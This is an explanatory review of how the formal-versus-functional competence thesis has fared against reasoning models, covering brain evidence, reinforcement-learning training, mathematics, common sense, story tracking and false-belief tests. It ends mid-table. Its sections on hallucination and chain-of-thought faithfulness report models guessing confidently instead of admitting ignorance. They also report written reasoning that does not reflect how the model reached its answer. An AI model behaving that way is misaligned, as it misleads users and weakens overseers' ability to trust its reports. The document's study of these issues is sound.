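# Formal and functional competence in language models: how Mahowald and Ivanova's thesis has fared against reasoning models

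## What the paper claimed and how its expectations can be scored

A large language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of these models, and their fluency revived an old argument about whether a machine that writes well must also think. In January 2023, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) proposed splitting the question in two in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. They held that the models of the day had nearly mastered the form of English but remained poor at much of what people use English for. Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Anna Ivanova, a cognitive scientist then at MIT, led the work. Their co-authors included the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, whose brain research supplied the idea.

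Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues published the revised *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences in March 2024. Six months later OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The base model is the model before this extra training.

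### Two kinds of competence

The authors define formal linguistic competence as the ability to get the form of a language right. It includes knowing what words mean, how they combine, and that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. In standard English, "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" takes a plural verb, even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before it. Formal competence also includes knowing thousands of idiosyncratic patterns. For example, "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine, because an adjective and a numeral come between the article and the noun.

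Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It depends on mental abilities that also operate without language, and the authors examine four of them:

- formal reasoning, which takes in logic, mathematics, computer code and unfamiliar problems;
- world knowledge, both facts and common sense;
- situation tracking, or keeping a running record of who and what is in a story and what state they are in;
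- social reasoning, which includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want.

Anyone who tells a teenager "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" needs grammar to build the sentence, but also has to know the law and make a small inference.

The line between formal and functional competence is less clear than the definitions suggest. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and of their combinations as formal, and general knowledge about the world as functional. They give "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as a clear example of the split. Models recognise that pattern as good English, but can fail when told that the syntax has improved and asked what follows for the semantics. Mahowald and colleagues class recognising the pattern as formal and drawing the inference as functional. But one could equally say that a speaker who cannot draw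 that inference does not know what the construction means, which would make the error a formal one.

The paper uses this distinction to argue against two fallacies. The first is assuming that a system that uses language well also thinks well. People make this assumption naturally because every fluent speaker they had met before could also think, and it led users to credit even Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, with intelligence. The second is assuming that a system that thinks badly is also bad at language, and therefore that models that make mistakes in arithmetic and common sense can teach us nothing about human language. The paper cites Noam Chomsky as an example of this dismissive attitude, because he compared deep learning to a bulldozer, useful but uninformative about language.

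The second inference is the contrapositive of the first, so a single system that writes fluently but reasons badly refutes both. Mahowald and colleagues took their example from an earlier experiment on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Researchers asked the model and human volunteers how to get a sofa onto the roof of a house, and other people rated the answers out of 7. With no restrictions, the sample answer from GPT-3 scored 3.6 and the human one 4.8. When the question ruled out pulleys, ladders and cranes, GPT-3 suggested, in good English, cutting the bottom off the sofa to fit it through a window. That answer scored 2.7, while the human answer, a large wooden ramp, scored 5.0. Even if every current model were good at both language and reasoning, fluency alone would still be poor evidence of reasoning.

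### The evidence from the brain

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. Fedorenko's group locates it in each volunteer by comparing brain activity during reading of sentences and of nonsense words. The volunteer then does another task in the scanner. The network responds to reading, hearing and producing sentences, and hardly at all to arithmetic, logic, computer code, music or judgements about other people's mental states. In a December 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Fedorenko put the number of people scanned at about 1,400. She likened the network specifically to "early LLMs".

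Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, lose nearly all ability to produce or understand language, but some can still do arithmetic, play chess, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, by contrast keep speaking but forget facts such as that pumpkins are orange, and this loss shows up even in tests that use pictures.

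Logic was the least settled case, because a syllogism looks so much like grammar. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, with at least 17 on each of three tasks. In the first, volunteers saw one list of numbers turn into another (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7) and had to find the rule. The second compared hard syllogisms with easy ones in similar wording, so that any difference in brain activity would come from the logic rather than the reading. The third used visual patterns. Harder syllogisms and harder patterns produced no significant extra response in the language network. The network responded slightly more when volunteers had to find a rule than when they applied a known one, but this difference was less than a quarter of the difference between its responses to sentences and to nonsense words.

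The same team tested two men with profound aphasia, who had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". One solved 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, in line with healthy people of their age, and both scored about two standard deviations above average on the pattern test. Two patients are a very small sample, but their results are strong evidence because both men should have failed if logical reasoning needed intact grammar. The study doesn't show whether a child needs language to learn to reason. Two of its researchers, Fedorenko and Joshua Tenenbaum, also co-wrote the original paper.

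Mahowald and colleagues had assigned logic, mathematics and code to the multiple demand network, a group of frontal and parietal areas that are strongly active during many difficult tasks. Kean and colleagues corrected this account when they found that rule-finding and pattern puzzles engage that network but syllogisms draw on other areas instead. The brain therefore uses different areas for different kinds of reasoning, and a model that copied its layout would need more than a language part and a thinking part.

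Other neuroscientists doubt that the brain's language areas have such clear boundaries. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, accuse Fedorenko, Ivanova and a colleague of "overreliance" on brain-scan tests of selectivity and of a "monolithic conception" of the network. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, stress that language processing needs constant interaction among widespread regions, including some beneath the cortex. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, go further and call the method circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test its selectivity for language in the same areas. They add that averaging over many small regions makes the network look more isolated than it is.

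These objections weaken the claim that language sits in one compact organ more than the claim that thought can proceed without language. The method Fedorenko's group uses to identify its areas does not prevent them from also responding to logic, and the aphasia results do not depend on the scanning method. The philosopher Guy Dove dissented more mildly, telling The New York Times (2024) that people may rehearse conversations when they think about something like democracy, so that language enhances thought without being necessary for it. Kean and colleagues would accept much of that, since they allow that words help people to store and offload intermediate results.

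### What the authors said, from 2023 to 2025

The paper's assessment of functional competence softened between its two versions. The January 2023 abstract says that models "fail on many tests requiring functional competence", and a later passage says that this competence "remains in its infancy". The March 2024 version says that performance "remains spotty" and often needs specialised training or outside help. The paper also became more confident about formal competence. The first version describes models as "on track" to acquire it, while the second says they already have a substantial amount, at least in English.

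In the 2024 conclusion, they also dropped the 2023 sentence that ruled out reaching a human-like artificial general intelligence "simply by getting really good at predicting upcoming words". Earlier in the 2024 version, they include a disclaimer: "we do not argue that functional linguistic competence is out of reach" for models built on language.

The kind of model being judged also changed, though less visibly. In 2023 "large language model" meant mainly a "pure" next-word predictor like the original GPT-3, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings, already counted as something more. A footnote excluded models that learn to write out intermediate steps on a "mental scratchpad", because the authors did not consider what was written there linguistic. In 2024 they discussed such steps directly and credited them with closing part of the gap in reasoning. In a McGovern Institute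 press release of March 2024, *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning*, Ivanova explained that ChatGPT had come out while the team was finishing the preprint and that they had since updated their arguments. A reasoning model is, among other things, a model with a very long scratchpad, so it falls outside the 2023 definition, but by the 2024 terms it looks more like an example of the specialised training the authors were asking for.

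In June 2024 Mahowald was still making a cautious version of the point, telling The New York Times that one can have "very fluent grammatical text that may or may not have coherent underlying thought". The newspaper also reported that he suspected chatbots were coming to mimic the brain's language network while falling short on reasoning.

Ivanova gave two talks in 2025, after o1's release, titled *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Ivanova, 2025, February) and *Dissociating Language and Thought in Humans and in Machines* (Ivanova, 2025, May). Their abstracts are nearly word for word the same. Both keep the distinction between formal and functional competence, its basis in neuroscience and the warning against confusing language with thinking, but neither claims that models fail at functional tasks. An abstract is weak evidence of a change of mind, and Ivanova may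 have given a verdict in the talks themselves. In print, the conceptual claim had stayed the same since 2023. The empirical claim had changed from models failing at functional tasks to models performing unevenly on them, and the 2025 abstracts leave it out.

### Four expectations and a scale

Mahowald and colleagues set out to describe models and did not write a list of forecasts. Four expectations nevertheless follow from what they wrote, mostly in the 2024 version:

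1. Next-word prediction is enough to give a model formal competence in English.
2. Next-word prediction is not enough by itself for functional competence, which will take specialised training or external modules, meaning separate programs such as a calculator that the model calls.
3. Models have particular weaknesses in each of the four domains, among them arithmetic with large numbers, false statements, references to things that do not exist in the story, and beliefs that a character should not hold.
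4. Models that master the use of language may need separate mechanisms for form and function, either designed in or formed during training.

The first claim had good support when the paper was written. BLiMP tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical ("The truck has clearly tipped over") and one ungrammatical ("The truck has ever tipped over"). A small model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Models also accept phrases like "Surprising though I know it may be", a pattern that appears only 58 times in a corpus of seven billion sentences. The authors limit the claim to English and are wary about languages with little written text.

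The expectation about training is hard to prove wrong, because "specialised training or external modules" covers nearly everything that developers have tried since. The only clear counterexample would be a base model that reasoned robustly after next-word prediction alone. Even that would not flatly contradict the authors, because they grant that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. Their closing remarks are more specific. They expect progress to come from combining language models with other models that represent abstract knowledge and support reasoning. A single network that learned to reason through further training, without being combined with another model, would count against this narrower expectation while still meeting the broader one.

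The authors' wording on separate mechanisms varies within the article. They write that successful models "will need to be modular" in one place and would "require or benefit from" separate mechanisms in another. Elsewhere they concede that a system without the brain's divisions could in theory behave the same way, and call built-in separation "perhaps the most fail-safe path". This report scores the weaker "may need" version, which almost no single result could refute. The weaknesses they name are those of models from 2023 and early 2024, so the report scores whether those weaknesses lasted. Their disappearance would not show that the authors had misjudged the models of that time.

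The paper gives no dates or probabilities for its expectations. It does set two standards of evidence. Performance should hold up when the wording or scenario changes, and evaluators should find out whether a model improved in general or was trained on the task. The second is often impossible to check with commercial models because their training data is secret.

In "Large Language Mistake", an article in The Verge, Benjamin Riley used the same neuroscience, Fedorenko's work, to make a much stronger claim: that language models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language" and do not reason. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a Substack essay that quotes and rebuts him, replies that separate brain areas do not imply separate information, because text carries the structure of the thinking that produced it and a system that learns from text may pick up some of that structure.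 The logic of this reply is right, since the separation of language and reasoning in human brains does not settle what an artificial network can learn from a trillion words. Riley's fallback position, that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" for general intelligence, is far closer to what Mahowald and colleagues wrote. A reasoning model that proves theorems counts against Riley's main claim, but it counts against theirs only if the model gained that ability from next-word prediction alone.

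A high score on a test shows only that a model can do the task. The expectation about training turns on what made the model able to do it, and the one about separate mechanisms on how the ability is organised inside. Each expectation receives one of four verdicts:

- Held: the later evidence bears it out across the tasks and models that researchers have examined.
- Held in part: it is right for some tasks or models, or in one half of its wording.
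- Failed: later models do what it said they would not, or got there by a route it ruled out.
- Cannot be tested: the wording is too loose for any result to count against it, or the evidence that would decide is not public.

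## Arithmetic, logic and mathematics

Some of Mahowald and colleagues' plainest evidence that language models reasoned badly came from arithmetic. GPT-3 could add and subtract two-digit numbers, but it failed at three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. GPT-4 handled small numbers well but still did badly with large ones. Models also failed at problems that took several steps or departed from the word patterns common in ordinary text. The usual explanation was that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the patterns in their training data.

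Models already made fewer mistakes when prompted to write a chain of thought, but still too many to be reliable. The paper therefore pointed to researchers who were connecting language models to outside programs, such as the mathematics software Mathematica or a probabilistic reasoning engine, and noted that this approach fitted the evidence from the brain. Developers built such systems, but also found that they could train models to write much better chains of thought.

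### Why written steps help

GPT-3 made mistakes on two-digit multiplications such as 47 × 36. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a few digits, and does a fixed amount of computation for each one. If it answers at once, it has to reach 1,692 with only the computation for a couple of tokens. If it writes out the steps, it can work out 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. Each step is an easier calculation, and its result stays in the text, where the model can use it later. Andrea de Varda, a postdoctoral researcher in Fedorenko's lab, explained in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (November 2025) that models needed "more space to perform the actual computations".

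A model trained only to predict text will write the sort of steps that people write, including wrong approaches and careless mistakes. Reinforcement learning favours the steps that lead to correct answers.

### How a reasoning model learns

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs problems whose answers a program can check. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the version that DeepSeek used for its R1 model:

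1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number is the solution's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

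Suppose a model tries 47 × 36 four times and gets the correct answer, 1,692, once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If three of the four were correct, each correct one would get about +0.6 and the wrong one about −1.7. A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on the model.

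The reward applies to a whole solution, so training makes a sound first line in a failed attempt less likely, along with the mistake that followed it. Over many thousands of problems, these misplaced penalties tend to cancel out, and useful habits, such as checking a result, become more common. Nobody has to write model answers or mark individual lines. But if all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

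The checker is an outside program, but a very simple one. In mathematics it may do no more than compare the final answer with a known one. It runs only during training, so the finished model answers questions without it.

### From o1 to the unit distance problem

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed how much this kind of training could do, but OpenAI didn't publish the training method or the model's full chains of thought. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and a description of its training, and anyone could read the model's chains of thought.

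Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* how DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and applied reinforcement learning directly to it, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote longer and longer solutions as training went on and began to reconsider its earlier steps, often after a word like "wait". Its output was also hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on written examples, including some 600,000 reasoning problems.

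Marjanović and colleagues then tested R1 on multiplication, with 40 pairs of numbers at each size and six attempts at each pair. R1 was always right when both numbers had up to six digits. Its results were mixed from seven to eleven digits, and it almost always failed above twelve. This was still a great improvement on GPT-3, which had failed with two-digit numbers.

A small, constant chance of error at each step can't explain how often R1 fails at long multiplications. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand takes 36 single-digit products, and multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes 144, so a constant error rate would produce roughly four times as many wrong answers. Since R1 gets almost no six-digit problems wrong, it would still get very few twelve-digit problems wrong. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that R1 sometimes keeps following a wrong approach, and sometimes finds the right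 answer but rejects it while checking. On medium-sized numbers, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning chain up to a point and then fell.

Performance in competition mathematics improved faster. In 2025 reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, without a calculator or a proof checker. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had helped. He answered that the model reasons as a person would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders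 have to rely on the company's account.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, relies on Lean, so it is much closer to the combined systems Mahowald and colleagues expected. Quanta Magazine also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems. Since a leading mathematician took part, that work is weaker evidence of what a language model can do alone.

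In 2025 researchers at Apple reported "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models once puzzles became complex enough. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that a training quirk in now obsolete models had caused the failure, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this quirk. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models using "surface-level" shortcuts to solve visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. Her result matters more than Apple's for the paper's standard of robustness, because a shortcut can fail as soon as the puzzle changes. But a shortcut of that kind seems unlikely to produce a new proof.

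### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Mahowald and colleagues expected that next-word prediction would not produce functional competence without specialised training or external modules. Reinforcement learning seems to be that kind of training. But perhaps the model had already learned from text how to reason, and reinforcement learning only makes it do so more often. In that case, next-word prediction achieved more than they expected.

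Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. With one attempt, the trained models did clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts.

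An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model that solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise the 1% to 60%, which greatly improves the score on a single attempt but adds little to the score over 256 attempts. The trained model also writes less varied solutions and may lose a rare method that used to solve some other problem.

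Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school-level word problems, and for 24 of them it had written at least one chain of thought that was sound throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and stayed within its limits. However, distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, extended the small model's range.

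Later work confirmed much of this. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two small models. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a trained model solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, against 12% for its base model, but the base model caught up when given more attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model's score rose from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the base model's rose from 4% to 40%.

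Other researchers found exceptions. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that took both images and text never solved the harder mazes in 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that it initially could not solve in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained it only on the hardest group of problems, it solved more problems in total than the base model.

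In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. To address this, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training. In each, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained it on a teacher's solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This result shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but because a teacher supplied the missing methods, it does not show that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

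So reinforcement learning can add some ability, but in these experiments it mostly made existing ability reliable. This still supports the expectation about training, because Mahowald and colleagues asked for robust performance, and a model that is right once in 200 attempts, with no way of picking out the right one, does not have it. Yue and colleagues' result also supports Mahowald and colleagues' concession about how much a model could learn from text alone, but it weakens their suggestion that language models would need to work alongside a different kind of model to reason.

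These experiments mostly used small models. Many had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none of the language models had more than 32 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the base model behind the unit distance proof would have found the proof in a few thousand attempts.

### How closely models match people

Fedorenko told MIT News in November 2025 that reasoning models had surprised her. Until recently, she said, she had been among the people saying that neural networks able to reason were "a long ways off", a more pessimistic forecast than the paper she had co-written. Then the new models appeared and did much better at mathematics and code.

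Her comments accompanied a study that de Varda led, published that month in the journal PNAS. A preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, had covered four kinds of reasoning, and the final version covered seven types of problem. These ranged from sums and syllogisms to the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the rule to a new grid. The researchers timed volunteers on each problem and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Within each type, R1 produced longer chains for problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.57. Across the seven types the correlation was 0.97, though that figure is based on only seven data points.

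It is less clear how much of this match comes from the reasoning training. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran a similar test with 120 people and 160 short stories, where the task was to pick the more likely explanation of what had happened. The correlations were 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

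Several researchers wrote to PNAS to dispute what the match meant, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the exchange. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of an OpenAI reasoning model and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also saw long chains for problems as easy as 2 + 2, and suspected that the length was a learned habit. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that the behaviour was similar, not the mechanism.

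Hu and Wang ran two OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort, and the match between chain length and human times hardly changed. This is limited evidence, because the setting barely altered the length of the chains, least of all in arithmetic. The comparisons between kinds of sum are stronger evidence. In 47 of 48, the kind that people find harder, such as one with three numbers instead of two, got the longer chain, which a fixed habit of wordiness would not produce.

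Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a sharper difference between people and models by separating successes from failures in the same data. People who solved a grid puzzle spent about a quarter longer on it than people who failed the same puzzle, whereas models that failed wrote longer chains than models that solved it. Everyday judgements about causes showed a similar pattern. The contrast was less clear in a task about relations between objects, partly because each model made only five to eight mistakes. Each model also tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. With that caveat, people often seem to give up on problems they can't solve, while models keep writing.

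### Why a chain of thought is not a record

A chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, because most of the model's computation happens inside the network and only the chosen tokens appear in the text. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step gets the same reward as a sound one. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write chains that reflect how they reached their answers.

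Experiments support his view. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In 2024 researchers at New York University found that a string of dots could replace written reasoning, presumably because extra tokens let a model do more computation regardless of their content. Another team found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on the answer.

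Kambhampati suspects that a model's chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and that models come closer to retrieving a solution than to deriving one. This is hard to reconcile with a proof of an open problem, which has no solution to retrieve, although its ingredients may all be in the literature. De Varda's conclusion is closer to that of the 2024 paper. Because the chains contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, he thinks the real computation probably happens in a non-linguistic form, as it does in people. The errors show that the text is an incomplete record of the computation, but not what form the hidden computation takes.

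### Verdict for this domain

The expectation that next-word prediction would not be enough on its own **held** for mathematics. Base models could reach many correct solutions, but only specialised training made them reliable. External modules were useful but not necessary. The paper's narrower expectation, that progress would come from combining language models with separate models for reasoning, **failed** here, because single networks reached Olympiad gold without them. The claim that models are weak with large numbers **held in part**. By early 2025 the weakness had moved from two-digit multiplication to numbers of seven digits or more, where R1 still made mistakes.

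## World knowledge, situation tracking and social reasoning

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. Everyday questions often can't be checked this way, so progress in mathematics may not carry over to common sense, following stories or reasoning about other people's beliefs. Mahowald and colleagues criticized language models separately on each of these.

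### World knowledge

Text on the web holds a great deal of knowledge, from who first walked on the moon to the taste of lemon. Mahowald and colleagues found four faults in what models made of it:

- Models made false statements, known as hallucinations, and sometimes cited sources that did not support them.
- They gave different answers when someone reworded a question, and an irrelevant sentence could distract them.
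- Their common sense was thin, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows.
- Their facts were hard to update. A person who hears that a country has a new president also grasps that the old one is now a former president. An engineer who edits that fact inside a model has to change the related facts too, and leave the rest alone.

Ivanova, Fedorenko, Tenenbaum and others built a test of common sense called EWoK, published in 2025. It covers 11 domains, from spatial relations such as left and right to social ones such as helping and hindering. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences that differ in a small detail. In an invented example, the contexts are "The lamp is left of the chair" and "The lamp is right of the chair", and the targets are "The chair is right of the lamp" and "The chair is left of the lamp". Each target fits only one context. Because both targets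 are equally ordinary, a model can't pass by preferring the more common one. The researchers can make new versions by swapping in other people, objects and places.

EWoK tested 20 open-weight models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on 4,374 items and collected 12,480 human measurements for comparison. Every model did worse than people overall, and the results varied greatly between domains. None of the 20 was a reasoning model, so EWoK confirms the complaint about common sense for the models of its time but doesn't show whether the weakness lasted.

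Much newer evidence on false statements comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate" by taking the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measuring how often it guessed instead of answering "I don't know". Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. If the first guesses on 24 of the remaining 40 and the second on only 2, their rates are 60% and 5%. The first makes twelve times as many false statements, even though both gave the same number of correct answers.

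In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows more. Mahowald and colleagues attributed hallucinations to models learning to produce plausible text regardless of whether it is true. But language models generally start by learning next-word prediction, so that alone can't explain a range from 4% to 59%.

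The later training probably accounts for much of the difference. A checker like those used in mathematics gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains. A developer who wants fewer false statements has to score wrong answers lower than "I don't know".

A chatbot that searches the web can name the current president without any change to its weights. Web search is an external module that gets around the problem of updating, much as the paper predicted, but the facts stored in the weights are as hard to edit as before.

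A more basic disagreement is about how much a model could learn about the world from text. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan and colleagues argued in 2026 that language itself carries a compressed model of the world. If they are right, a network that learns to predict text well should also learn much of that model. Mahowald and colleagues could accept most of this, but compression usually leaves something out, and by their account it leaves out the things people find too obvious to mention.

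The expectation that language models would remain weak in world knowledge was partly right. Some of the strongest models still guess at half or more of the questions they can't answer, while others rarely do.

### Situation tracking

Mahowald and colleagues used the example "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." to illustrate a mistake that language models made and people would not. Both sentences are grammatical, but a reader keeping track of the story knows of no dog that "the dog" could refer to. The researchers cited some evidence that models could keep track of a story in this way, but thought it debatable whether a language model could do so robustly on its own, even over a short text.

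One way to test situation tracking is to describe an object being moved and ask where it ended up. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on HiToM, a set of stories that includes such questions. In one story, a green pepper starts in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves it to a bottle, Lily moves it to a pantry and Alexander moves it back to the suitcase, while other people come and go. The model has to pick the pepper's real location from 15 options.

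OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, got every such question right. Five other models scored between 97% and nearly 100%, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training. Only the small Qwen3-8B did much worse, scoring about 85% with reasoning on or off. So for simple stories, the ability seems to have come from general improvements in models, with long chains of thought adding little.

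Models still occasionally make mistakes like the one about Arthur's dog. Gong and colleagues read the chains of thought behind wrong answers in their tests and found cases where a model concluded something the story didn't support. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) questioned several models about more complicated social stories. GPT-5 and a Claude model with reasoning turned on remembered all the facts correctly, while DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini made mistakes at one of five levels of difficulty. One error in these tests was to infer that a character needed to buy a card for his grandmother, when he only wanted the postage to send it.

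Mahowald and colleagues also worried about long texts. Developers were building models that could take in more words at once, but attending to every word of a book to summarise it is very inefficient. Mahowald and colleagues thought a more human approach might be to summarise each chapter and then combine the summaries. The pepper story has 13 short lines, so a perfect score on it doesn't show how well a model would handle a novel.

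Fedorenko, Ivanova and Nancy Kanwisher, who co-wrote the original paper, later restated the whole issue as a distinction between shallow and deep understanding in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026). Shallow understanding means recognising the words, working out how they fit together and forming a rough idea of the meaning from how people usually talk. Deep understanding means building a model of the people, objects and places described. The sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" shows the difference, because it sounds fine until one tries to work out what it would mean.

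Casto and colleagues propose that the brain's language network reaches only a shallow understanding of what it processes. It works on about a sentence at a time, and it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Deeper understanding requires it to pass information to other brain areas, which they call exportation. The evidence for this is clear for theory of mind. When people read about a character's beliefs, the areas that process other people's mental states become active, even if the readers are not asked about the story. The evidence is thinner for scenes, physical events and movement, and Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies found no exportation.

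This account also revises the 2024 paper, which had assigned situation models to a single default network. Casto and colleagues point out that this network appears to consist of two separate ones, so a situation model may depend on several systems working together. They have also become more cautious about machines. Their example of a system with only shallow understanding is GPT-2, from 2019, and they leave open whether an artificial system needs extra modules for deep understanding. They also note that researchers have no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply someone has understood a text. Without one, nobody can tell whether a model that always finds the pepper has understood the story deeply or shallowly.

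For short texts, the expectation that models would remain weak at situation tracking **failed**.

### Social reasoning

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a false-belief task. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves them to a bag. The person taking the test has to say where the keys are and where Anna will look for them. The keys are in the bag, but Anna will look in the drawer, because she didn't see Ben move them.

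If Ben then phones Anna and tells her where the keys are, she will look in the bag. This version is a control, because a model that has only learned that absent characters look in the old place will still answer "the drawer". Mahowald and colleagues recounted that one researcher claimed language models had mastered false-belief tasks, and another soon showed that their scores fell below chance with simple controls like this one. Guessing would produce scores at chance, so a model that scores lower must be following a rule that gives the wrong answer.

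#### False beliefs and true ones

Reasoning models still have this problem. De Haan and colleagues tabulate results that Hyunwoo Kim and others collected in 2025 on a reworded set of such stories. In a true-belief item, the character knows where the object is.

| Model | False-belief items | True-belief items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
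| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

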